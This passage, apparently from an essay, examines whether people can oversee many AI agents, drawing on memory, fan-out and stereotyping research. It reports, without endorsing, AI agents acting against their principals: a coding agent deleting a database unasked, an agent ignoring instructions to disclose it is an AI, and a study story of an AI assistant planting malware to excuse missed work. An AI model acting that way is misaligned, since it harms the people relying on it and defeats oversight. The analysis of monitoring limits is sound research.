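A more serious objection to the 2011 experiment is that partners such as Ulrich had no consistent character to learn. The computer chose each partner's action at random, so participants had to replace what they remembered after every meeting, and nothing they learned about a partner helped them predict its next action. By contrast, a manager who learns that one of her bookkeepers guesses can keep using that knowledge for months.

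In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens, 2011), 126 participants each played the prisoner's dilemma for money with twenty simulated partners, meeting every partner ten times. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Each partner kept to one strategy. Some never cooperated, while the rest played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. The participants did not know that a memory test would follow.

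They did very well on it. Ten minutes after the game they recognised 99.1% of their partners among unfamiliar faces, and a week later 98.3%. Volstorf and colleagues also report high accuracy at sorting partners into cooperators and cheats. The participants acted on what they had learned, too. They cooperated with the cooperative partners 41% of the time in the first round and 71% in the tenth, and a week later they started again at 73%. (The analysis leaves out 27 participants who hardly ever cooperated and so had little chance to discover who would return the favour.)

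This is the best evidence against the second premise. Twenty is more than a few, and a week is longer than many agents last. Similarly, a schoolteacher usually gets to know the habits of thirty pupils over a term. The premise looks right about keeping up with recent behaviour, but too pessimistic about remembering stable, simple characters that a person has had time to learn.

Participants were also better at remembering whichever type was rare, whether that was four cheats or four cooperators among the twenty partners. With ten of each, there was no difference. These comparisons take guessing into account, because someone who assumes everybody is honest will be right about most members of an honest group without remembering any of them. Earlier researchers had suspected that people have a special memory for cheats, but according to *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in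 a sequential Prisoner’s Dilemma game* (2017), more recent studies favour a flexible mechanism of this kind.

An overseer whose agents are mostly reliable might therefore remember the few bad ones, provided their bad behavior is visible. In this game, the cheats cheated at every meeting, and the participants saw the outcome each time. An overseer who sees only some of an agent's work may never find out that it is one of the bad ones. The coding agent at PocketOS, for example, might have looked like all the others until its login failed.

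An overseer also needs to know more about an agent than which of two types it belongs to, since an agent that is careful with missing files may be reckless with failed logins. If five kinds of circumstance matter, an overseer of twenty agents has a hundred facts to remember instead of twenty. There may be only five if the agents all run on one model with the same instructions.

### What people do when memory fades

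An overseer who has forgotten how an agent behaved still has to decide whether to approve its next action. Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024) studied a similar situation in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*. They had 83 people in Japan play 180 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups that grew and shrank, with up to five partners at a time. The partners were computer programs, though the participants thought they were playing against the other people in the room. Each program's tendency to cooperate drifted up and down.

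In 70% of rounds overall, participants did to a partner what that partner had last done to them. The longer it had been since they last met the partner, the less often they did this and the more they followed their own general tendency to cooperate or refuse. For most people this meant cooperating more. But 23 of the 83 participants refused to cooperate in most rounds, and they cooperated even less as the gap between meetings grew, so participants were not simply becoming more forgiving with time.

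To explain this, the researchers fitted a model in which the share of a memory that survives after d rounds is 0.638^d, or 64% after one round, 26% after three and about 1% after ten. This model predicted people's choices much better than a version with perfect memory.

This is far steeper than the forgetting in Berlin, where participants still knew the answer about half the time after nine intervening encounters. The results probably differ because the two studies measured memory differently. Stevens and colleagues asked people directly and paid them for correct answers. Zajkowski and colleagues inferred memory from choices, and they acknowledge that they did not test it. A participant may have remembered what a partner did ten rounds earlier but decided that it no longer mattered, which would have been sensible with partners whose mood kept changing.

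Whether the participants forgot old information about individuals or merely stopped caring about it, they stopped using it in their decisions and followed their own temperament instead. If overseers do the same, a trusting one will approve the agents they have lost track of without checking them, and a suspicious one will re-check them all. Each will treat careless and careful agents alike, while feeling consistent. This differs from the third premise, that people in this position judge an individual by its group. But the partners in this game did not belong to visible groups, so the participants had no group to judge them by.

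### Faces, names and notes

All these experiments used photographs of human faces, and most of the participants were students or other young adults. An agent may be identified only by a label such as "reviewer-3". Faces are richer cues than labels, so people's memory for agents could well be worse than their memory for faces.

In the Berlin experiment, participants had trouble connecting a partner with what he had done, even though his face and name were on the screen when the question appeared. Giving each agent a portrait would help people identify agents, which they already do well, rather than remember what each one did.

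Notes would help far more. Stevens and colleagues took back the printed instructions before the task began so that participants couldn't write on them. With a pencil and a list of names, any participant could have scored close to 100%. Software already logs what agents do, and a written record can cover thousands of agents as easily as ten. The limits described here apply to unaided memory, which companies don't have to rely on.

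A record is useful only if the overseer looks at it, and they may lack the time or attention to do so, or see no reason to. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete a folder, and the log records that it deleted the wrong one last month. An overseer who has forgotten the mistake will probably not check the log before approving the request, unless the software displays the old entry beside it.

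## How many agents a person can attend to at once

The second premise, that a person can hold accurate, up-to-date impressions of only a few individuals, concerns attention as well as memory. Good records can help with memory, but an overseer still needs time to read them, and an impression goes out of date when nobody checks on the individual. Human factors researchers have studied this limit on attention since the early 2000s, mostly with robots. They usually measure fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can run at once to a set standard.

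### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a person can leave an agent alone before its performance drops below the standard. Interaction time is how long the person spends on the agent when they come back to it. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the formula, which they credit to Olsen and Goodrich:

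fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If an agent can work alone for 24 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, its fan-out is (24 + 6) ÷ 6 = 5. The overseer spends 6 minutes with each of the other four agents while the first works alone, then returns to the first.

This assumes that the overseer remembers what each agent was doing. If recalling it takes another three minutes, interaction time rises to nine minutes and fan-out falls to (24 + 9) ÷ 9, or about 3.7. Recall will probably take longer as the overseer takes on more agents, since people forget more when they have dealt with other agents in between.

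### What the formula leaves out

At a fan-out of five, the overseer can stay busy every minute without keeping any agent waiting only if the agents need help one after another. Real agents need help at irregular times. If the time an agent works alone and the time the overseer spends helping it both vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) predicts that about one of the five agents will be waiting at any moment. An agent will wait about seven and a half minutes each time it needs help, yet the overseer will be idle for a fifth of the day.

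Problems with a common cause make the waits longer. If a change to shared code breaks the work of all five agents at once, the last one waits 24 minutes for the overseer to reach it. With fifty agents, the last one would wait almost five hours.

The formula also leaves out the value of getting to know an agent. Time spent reading how an agent reached its result counts as interaction time, so it lowers fan-out even if the overseer learns something useful about that agent.

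Neglect time is also hard to measure when failures are hidden. A bookkeeper who guesses missing amounts interrupts her manager less often than one who stops to ask. If the manager takes silence as a sign of good work, she will estimate a longer neglect time for the guesser and conclude that she could manage more people who work that way.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

In an early experiment by Olsen and Wood, people assigned destinations to simulated robots searching an area. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, report that fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, levelled off at about eight in this experiment, with diminishing returns from adding more. Olsen and Wood suspected that the number depended heavily on the task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*,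 go further and consider it impractical to define one swarm size that people can manage in general.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured both what pilots knew about their drones and how much the drones accomplished. Six experienced pilots wore a headset that showed simulated drones inspecting buildings in a miniature model of a city. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to relaunch them after charging, take over when the positioning signal failed, and redirect them to neglected surfaces. Each pilot supervised fleets of five, ten and fifteen drones, for seven minutes per fleet.

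Xu and colleagues had estimated the fan-out in advance from trials with three other pilots. A drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 263 ÷ 24.8 = 10.6 drones. The 24.8 seconds included about five for the pilot to work out what was going on. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound because real flights would bring delays, poorer video and greater risks.

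The researchers paused the simulation three times during each flight, hid the display and asked the pilot questions. Some were about the mission, such as which buildings had drones working on them, and others were about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why. A score of 1 meant the pilot's answers were entirely correct.

| Drones | Awareness of drones | Awareness of mission | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total, roughly |
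|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32.1 | 482 |

When pilots went from five drones to ten, the amount of work done nearly doubled, but their awareness of the drones fell by about a quarter. A company that looked only at the usual measure, the number of points inspected, would have missed this loss.

With five drones, pilots often stepped in to improve a route. With fifteen, they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in real life, ten would be pushing it, and fifteen was only for a simulator.

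These figures are rough because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. Work per drone may also have dropped at fifteen drones partly because the building had only 532 points to inspect, so the largest fleet was running out of points to inspect. The pilots were asked only about the drones' present state, but an overseer of AI agents also needs to know the agents' dispositions. The pilots had no dispositions to learn because all the drones ran the same software. Still, an overseer who doesn't know which agents have stopped is unlikely to know how each one behaves when it gets stuck.

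The number of agents may also change during the day as agents start and finish subagents. Hunt and colleagues had 34 people watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and name the colour of the one that vanished. When the number of drones had just fallen slightly, people reported at least as much effort as when it had stayed the same. Sudden increases of eight or more made them less accurate. The effects were modest and the task was artificial, but an overseer who hands back two of ten agents may not feel the benefit immediately.

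### One person and 174 vehicles

Some people direct far more than fifteen machines. In November 2021, at the last field experiment of a US military research programme, one person controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles with a system that Taranta and colleagues built. The operator chose a tactic for the swarm, and software broke it into steps for the individual vehicles.

Taranta and colleagues explain that when an operator commands robots one at a time, the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, or faster if the robots have to coordinate. For example, someone steering two robots that push a box by its corners has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. When one command serves the whole swarm, adding another robot takes the operator little extra effort.

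Someone who commands the swarm as a whole does not have to follow each vehicle, but that becomes a problem when one breaks down. Hunt and colleagues observe that operators often still need access to individual machines to diagnose faults, even when a summary display makes their work easier.

Becker and colleagues put thousands of people in charge of swarms through an online game. Every robot received the same command, and players steered up to 500 of them at once. In one version, the researchers compared four displays, which showed:

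- every robot
- the swarm's average position
- the average position with an ellipse for how spread out the robots were
- an outline drawn around the outermost robots.

Players finished fastest with the average and the ellipse, slower when they saw every robot, and slowest with the outline. Test players complained that one robot stuck behind an obstacle would stretch the outline across the screen and hide where most of the swarm was.

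An overseer looking for misbehaviour would want that irritating feature, because the outline was the only summary display that made a single stray robot obvious. One robot among a hundred barely changes the average. A display that suits someone steering a group may therefore work poorly for finding the member that has gone wrong.

### Checking one agent's work

With robots, researchers can usually tell when performance has dropped, because a drone stops or a search takes longer. This is harder with AI agents, whose work can look finished when it is wrong.

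A person cannot read everything that even one agent writes as fast as it writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote between 34 and 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those speeds, a person who reads every word can keep up with between a ninth and a sixth of an agent's output. People therefore sample or skim, and then have to judge whether they have seen enough.

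In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of silent defects, participants completed six programming tasks with an agent, one at a time. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect, although the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session).

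The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on repairs, but the difference shows how easy it would be to overestimate fan-out. If an agent ran for 24 minutes between checks, an overseer who spent 5.8 minutes on each check would seem able to run five agents, while one who spent 10.8 minutes could run about three. The overseer with five agents would feel almost as confident as the one with three but would probably miss more defects.

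A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that participants caught a silent defect 12 times out of 24 when it came straight after a task in which the agent had failed openly, but only once in 11 attempts when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, it is a problem for anyone overseeing many agents, because most of the work they see will follow a satisfactory piece from another agent.

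Better displays can save time without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, on an agent that searches the web. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed this three times.

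The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. With a flowchart of its steps, participants identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65%. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable, but an agent can make mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan.

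The third study linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record of the agent's actions. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall, they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Under the fan-out formula, the faster checks would be an improvement because they shorten interaction time. But an overseer who used the saved time to take on more agents would be relying on judgements that were barely more accurate, and would be more confident when accepting wrong answers.

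### Running several AI agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom ran between two and four coding agents at a time. Three was the most common number. The developers missed error messages and requests for clarification more often than any other signals. They would return to a window and find its agent had been waiting for an answer. After concentrating on another window, one developer couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in the first.

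Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which agents were running, finished or waiting, and had 16 developers use it for one project and work without it on another. Each project had six small programming jobs and a 20-minute limit. With the dashboard, participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest point and completed 5.7 jobs, compared with 2.31 agents and 4.2 jobs without it. They also rated themselves better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them (6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

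Participants' ratings of their sense of control and of how well they had redirected the agents rose by only 0.4 and 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The dashboard helped people find the agent that needed them but didn't make it much easier to correct. The study also left out code review, which is often a large part of the job, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary work. Six short tasks don't require many agents, so 3.25 agents is not an upper limit.

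Practitioners' anecdotal reports range from about four agents to hundreds, but they count different things. Some people with four agents lose track of which is doing what. Others run ten to fifteen by writing out each task in detail beforehand, and throw away about half of the results. Long and colleagues interviewed one developer who had used 20 sessions at once, but only for small, isolated problems. Another, with five or six, was constantly answering questions and compared it to "doing full-time coding again".

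Koetsier (2026), in *He runs 100s of AI agents … here's how*, interviewed Steve Ancheta, whose company sells an agent platform for sales teams. The hundreds in the title are specialised agents working behind what looks to the user like a single agent. The user instructs that agent and judges its results, so the demand on the user's attention is closer to that of one agent than of hundreds. Koetsier has two agents doing regular work, and mentions that one doesn't always introduce itself as an AI assistant in emails, despite standing instructions to do so. The agent sent few enough emails for Koetsier to notice this tendency.

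### More autonomy, fewer observations

The most direct way to raise fan-out is to build agents that can work longer without help, but an overseer then sees less of each one. If each interaction still takes six minutes, an overseer has time for 80 in an eight-hour day, no matter how many agents there are.

| Time an agent works alone | Fan-out | Interactions with each agent per day |
|---|---|---|
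| 24 minutes | 5 | 16 |
| 1 hour 54 minutes | 20 | 4 |
| 4 hours 54 minutes | 50 | 1.6 |

Suppose one interaction in ten involves a failed login, and an overseer wants to see an agent handle three of them before forming an opinion. That takes an average of 30 interactions with the agent, or about two days if the overseer has five agents and nearly four working weeks if they have fifty. Many agents will have finished their work and disappeared by then.

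An overseer can learn more from each interaction when the agent has been working for longer. Five hours of work may include several failed logins, and the log will show what the agent did about them. But reading the log takes time. If it lengthens each interaction from six minutes to 30, the fan-out of an agent that works alone for 4 hours 54 minutes falls from 50 to about 11.

The interactions that remain are also a biased sample. An overseer who responds only to alerts, like the pilots with fifteen drones, gets to know the agents that ask for help. PocketOS's coding agent did not ask for help, so an overseer waiting for requests would not have heard from it before the database was deleted.

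Some developers see even less of their agents' mistakes. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi et al., 2026), a study of 19 developers and public discussions on Reddit, found that some people have other agents do the monitoring and the first review. This saves attention and may well catch errors that a tired person would miss. But the developer then doesn't see the mistakes the reviewing agent has dealt with, which would have shown how the original agent tends to fail.

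Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about its current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Asking for approval at every step isn't a good remedy, because people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The paper draws on research into automation and AI assistants generally, so it is better evidence that AI agents have this effect than of how large the effect is.

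No study described here measured whether people get worse at predicting each agent's behaviour as the number of agents grows. The drone experiment, which comes closest, suggests that awareness of individual agents can decline well before output does. The second premise therefore seems to hold for attention when the agents differ, although the number of agents at which it begins to matter will depend on the work.

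Having few interactions with each agent matters less when the agents are alike. If all fifty agents run on one model with the same instructions, the overseer still has 80 interactions a day with roughly one character, which is plenty. If the fifty agents use ten combinations of model and instructions, the overseer has an average of eight interactions a day with each combination, compared with 1.6 with each agent.

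## Judging an agent by its group

The argument's third premise is that overseers judge each agent by its group when they have more agents than they can know individually. They might instead follow their own temperament, as people did in Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, but the partners in that experiment did not belong to visible groups. AI agents usually do, because an overseer can see that an agent writes code, comes from a certain vendor, or is simply an AI.

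Most of the evidence comes from people judging other people, though in some recent studies people judge other AIs after one AI fails.

### From the group to the individual

*A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes* (Fiske and Neuberg, 1990) gives the best-known account of how people form impressions. Suppose a new bookkeeper arrives from a staffing agency that his manager believes cuts corners. She almost instantly categorizes him as one of the agency's workers, which brings to mind her thoughts and feelings about them. If he doesn't matter to her, she goes on seeing him as one more agency worker.

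If he does matter, and she has the time and energy, she starts to pay attention to what he does. She first tries to fit it to the group she has already put him in, because that is less work than starting again. Careless ledgers fit easily, but if his are immaculate, she may look for a better group, such as agency workers who used to be auditors, or compare him with someone she knows. She forms an impression from his own record only when no group fits, and the agency is then just one item in that record.

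The manager can stop at any point because she has lost interest or run out of time, and start again later if he surprises her. Fiske and Neuberg say these stages differ by degree, so an impression can draw partly on the group and partly on the individual.

This account is the main theoretical support for the third premise. Every step after the first takes attention, and an overseer does not have more of it when there are more agents, so more of the agents should remain at the first step. An agent with a hidden fault is especially likely to stay there, because its work looks like the other agents' work and the overseer has no reason to look further.

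### Who said what?

Psychologists can study the first step without asking people about their prejudices, using an experiment known as "who said what". *The correct way to test the hypothesis* describes the usual procedure. Participants see photographs of eight speakers, each of whom makes three statements, and form impressions of them. After a short unrelated task, they take a surprise test in which they match all 24 statements to the speakers. Researchers then look at which speakers the participants confuse with each other. Someone who has grouped the speakers by sex will credit one woman's statement to another woman more often than to a man.

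Random guessing produces more cross-group errors than within-group errors. If four of the eight speakers are women and one of them made the remark, the wrong answers are three women and four men. Researchers therefore multiply the number of cross-group errors by 0.75 before comparing the two counts, as *Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?* explains.

The groups people sort others into can change quickly. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants spent four minutes watching members of two rival basketball teams argue. Each team had two black and two white men. When all eight wore grey shirts, participants grouped them strongly by race (an effect size of 0.67, where 0 means no grouping) and less strongly by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt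 colour, grouping by team rose to 0.79 and grouping by race fell to 0.49. In a repeat with different men, grouping by race fell from 0.57 to 0.15, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Pietraszewski and colleagues conclude that people keep track of who is cooperating with whom, and rely on race when it seems to predict this. In their experiments, friendly conversations between members of two charities weakened grouping by race, even though everyone wore the same grey shirt. Grouping by sex did not weaken.

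People don't necessarily group others by a conspicuous feature. In *Who Do We Remember?*, Chaudhuri, Bobrow and Chatterjee (2026) gave 497 people the test, using faces that differed in sex, race and whether they had a burn scar. Participants matched about 10 of the 24 statements to the wrong face. In about 65% of a typical participant's errors, the wrong face was the same sex as the right one. It was the same race in 48% and from the same scar group in 42% (percentages converted from the published scores). Random guessing would give 43%. So people grouped the faces clearly by sex, slightly by race and not at all by scar. Chaudhuri and colleagues didn't apply the usual correction, so their scores make people look slightly averse to grouping by scar.

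The error patterns are an imperfect measure. *Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions* points out that other mental processes also affect them. Confusing two members of a group is also different from believing a stereotype about them, but confusion alone could cause trouble for an overseer. If one of several testing agents skips a test, the overseer may misremember which one did it and check the wrong agent.

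None of these experiments used AI agents. If the results carry over, how an overseer groups agents will depend partly on the software. A dashboard that colours agents by project would probably encourage the overseer to group them by project.

### Outgroup homogeneity

People also tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. Knowing fewer outsiders can't fully explain this effect, because *Our Robots, Our Team* cites research in which it appeared in competitive settings even when people had equal information about both groups.

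The effect is well established for human groups. *Human Face-Selective Cortex Does Not Distinguish between Members of a Racial Outgroup* calls it robust across groups and cultures, but its brain scans showed the effect only for male faces, and all the scanned participants were white.

In *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, Nafcha and Hertz (2024) studied how group membership affects learning about individuals. They had 680 people play an online game in which five players collected stars on a grid. A player could give up a move to "zap" another player, removing them from the game for three turns. Each participant played with four computer programs but was not told that they were programs. Some programs zapped a rival who stood between them and a star, and others moved away.

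In the main version, participants chose blue or orange for themselves and played with two programs of each colour. A program's colour had no effect on its behaviour. Participants could watch every move for 100 turns, but they still zapped players of the other colour more often, whatever those players had done.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a model in which a participant updates two beliefs after each zap. Both use the same formula:

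new belief = old belief + rate × (1 − old belief)

One rate applies to the player that zapped, and another to its team-mate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a participant thinks each orange player has a 20% chance of zapping, and then one of them does. If the rate for that player is 0.5, the participant's estimate for it rises to 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. If the rate for the team-mate is 0.25, the estimate for the team-mate rises to 40%, although it has done nothing. Similar formulas lower the estimates when a player passes up a chance to zap.

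According to the fitted model, participants were more willing to zap the other team from the start, and they learned more readily from its bad behaviour. When one of its players behaved well, they were also less likely to credit the other, so one player's good behaviour did little to improve the team's reputation.

Most people can remember four players individually, so judging by group can begin before people reach the limits of their memory. An overseer's agents are not usually rivals, though, and participants had little reason to be careful because their pay was fixed. But *Category-Based Learning About Deviant Outgroup Members Hinders Performance in Trust Decision Making* concludes from repeated trust decisions that people may still judge by group when they are highly motivated to judge individuals and have the means to do so.

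### Busy overseers and powerful ones

Pietraszewski and colleagues list mental load among the factors known to reduce racial stereotyping, although it leaves people's tendency to group by race intact. This complicates the prediction that busy people should stereotype more because judging people as individuals takes attention.

A possible explanation is that remembering a stereotype takes some effort too. *The Dynamic Interactive Model of Person Construal* notes that seeing a member of a group brings the stereotype to mind only under certain conditions. It cites 1991 experiments by Gilbert and Hixon, in which busy people were less likely to think of the stereotype but more likely to apply it once they had thought of it. An overseer who already believes that one vendor's agents are careless may therefore rely on that belief more on a busy day, while an overseer without such a belief may have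 no stereotype to apply.

In the continuum account, people who need to justify their power over someone look for information that fits the stereotype, while people who need someone's help to reach a shared goal pay more attention to the individual. An overseer has power over the agents and also needs their work, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Neither effect seems to have had a large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting the data. A company should not assume that a lighter workload or a less authoritative job title would stop its overseers from stereotyping agents.

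### When individual information wins

People often use what they know about an individual when judging them. In early experiments, described in *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others*, Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues found that participants relied on a person's group when the person fitted it easily, and on the person's own attributes when the fit was poor.

The psychologists Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard went further in 1996, arguing that group information has no built-in priority and that people weigh it together with everything else they know. Each piece of information can change the meaning of another, so a curt message may seem efficient from a senior engineer and rude from a new recruit. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, information about the individual affected people's judgements much more than the stereotype did.

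Volstorf and colleagues' experiment also fits this view, since people treated each partner according to its own record. However, the partners had no team colours, and their behaviour was unusually consistent.

This is a serious objection to the third premise. If an agent's own record is clear and in front of the overseer, the overseer will probably use it. The premise is more plausible for agents whose records are thin, mixed or not in view, and an overseer with fifty agents is likely to have many such agents.

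### When one algorithm fails

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report the largest set of experiments on AI in *Algorithmic Transference*. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, they found that people generalise the failure of one algorithm more widely than the failure of one person.

In the first study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar stories produced gaps of about half a point in a nationally representative sample and in a sample of people with a background in computing or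 engineering.

People may expect algorithms to make more mistakes. To reduce the effect of that expectation, participants in the next study were all told that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations were wrong. The gap was still 0.67 points. Participants also rated the algorithms doing this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.60) than the people doing it (4.46). In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points. But participants rated the similarity after making their predictions, so some may have been justifying those predictions. Participants who scored well on a quiz about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly.

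An experiment that changed people's beliefs about how similar algorithms are provides better evidence. Some participants read that different states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. Their average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 for participants who had not read this. The rating for a second person was about 4.4 in both groups. A general dislike of algorithms should not disappear when people learn that algorithms differ. However, reading this message was close to being told what to answer.

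Longoni and colleagues also found that the gap was larger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology. Temperament therefore matters here as well.

The effect disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. The average rating was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people no longer see the combination as an outgroup. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch mistakes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed more than half of the silent defects, so this confidence in human overseers may be misplaced.

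These studies leave two questions open. Every participant in the main experiments read about a failure, so the results don't show how much the story changed anyone's opinion. Participants also knew nothing else about Kentucky's algorithm, so they judged it by its group. They might have ignored Arkansas if they had seen ten years of accurate calculations from Kentucky. An overseer is in a similar position with a new agent, but not with one whose work they have checked for a month.

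Generalising may also be more reasonable for software than for people, because Kentucky could have bought the same program as Arkansas but would almost certainly not have hired the same clerk. Longoni and colleagues think government systems probably differ because different contractors and agencies build them, but most participants had no way of knowing that.

### The assistant that installed malware

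*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared a story about deliberate wrongdoing with a version in which nothing went wrong. In the first experiment, 720 participants from the United States each read about an office assistant, either an AI chatbot or a human, that did calculations, solved problems and summarised information.

In the harmful version, the department had an important deadline, and the assistant intentionally downloaded malware onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work, and many of them got into trouble for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant followed the normal procedure to download specialised software, and everyone carried on as usual.

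Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do bad things, such as breaking the law against orders, and good things, such as saving someone from danger at risk to itself. They also rated how much moral concern it deserved, and answered the same questions about chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, depending on which group it belonged to. The ratings of bad behaviour are the most useful here because they come closest to what an overseer needs to predict.

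The second experiment, with 684 participants, used almost the same story but gave the assistant a name, Ezal. The researchers had tested names on 124 people to find one that sounded less human than "Jordan" and less artificial than "XZ103". This time participants rated AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group rated | Likelihood of bad behaviour after the neutral story (1–7) | After the harmful story | Increase |
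|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, a single saboteur damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants, and the difference in damage was small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, the AI's sabotage still damaged the reputation of AIs in general, but the human's sabotage had almost no effect on opinions of humanity.

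The experiments can't show that a name protects a human's group but not an AI's, because three things changed between them. The assistant gained a name, the group grew from assistants to all AIs or all humans, and each participant rated both groups instead of one. The wider group alone may explain the result, since most people would hesitate to judge all humans by one bad office assistant, named or not.

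Manoli and colleagues suggest that outgroup homogeneity explains the difference. People know how varied humans are but may think AIs are all much the same. The researchers acknowledge that this is a guess, since they did not measure how similar participants thought AIs were.

The baseline ratings suggest another explanation. Participants who read the neutral story already thought humans in general were fairly likely to behave badly. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants rated AIs as less likely to misbehave than humans. The double standard is therefore in how far opinions moved. Adults have known good and bad people all their lives, so they learn little about humanity from one more saboteur. Manoli and colleagues also mention people's lack of experience with AIs. If inexperience is the main cause, an overseer who has worked with agents for years should generalise less from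 one incident than these participants did.

Participants judged Ezal, the AI at fault in the harmful story, mostly by what it had done, but they also applied part of that judgement to AIs they knew nothing about. Ezal's rating was 2.79 points higher after the harmful story than after the neutral one. The rating for AIs in general was 1.10 points higher, about two-fifths of the difference for Ezal.

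### Kinds of AI and teams of robots

People see differences between kinds of AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated the mental and moral qualities of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. The ratings varied among the AIs, especially on how far they could act morally or immorally. But it is easier to tell a chatbot from a self-driving car than to tell apart two coding agents in a group of fifty.

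It also matters whether people see an AI as part of their own group. When Longoni and colleagues asked people how far various workers belonged to the same group as themselves, algorithms used by the government scored 1.86 out of 7 and humans scored 5.34. An overseer may see agents more as members of the team, because they work on the overseer's own projects.

Research on robots gives some support to this idea. *Our Robots, Our Team* reports that, in earlier experiments with mixed teams, the difference in how people treated humans and robots was larger on their own team than on the other team. This suggests that people notice more differences within their own team, even when it includes machines. But the experiments compared robots with humans, so they don't show whether people can tell one robot on their team from another.

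Newer work is consistent with the results from the stories about benefits and malware. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of spillover robust and describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed poorly. Neither Longoni and colleagues' experiments nor Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, which found the double standard, seems to have been directly replicated yet.

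### From readers to overseers

Participants in the AI studies were members of the public who read a short story and answered questions. They had not worked with the AI that failed, and they faced no consequences for wrong predictions. An overseer sees agents succeed and fail over days or weeks, and has a reason to care which ones are reliable.

More important for the third premise, none of these studies varied how many agents a working overseer supervised. To test the premise, researchers could give overseers five, twenty or fifty agents, include some whose records contradict their group's reputation, and ask for predictions about each agent. If the premise is right, the predictions should follow the agents' own records when there are five agents and move towards the groups' reputations as the number grows.

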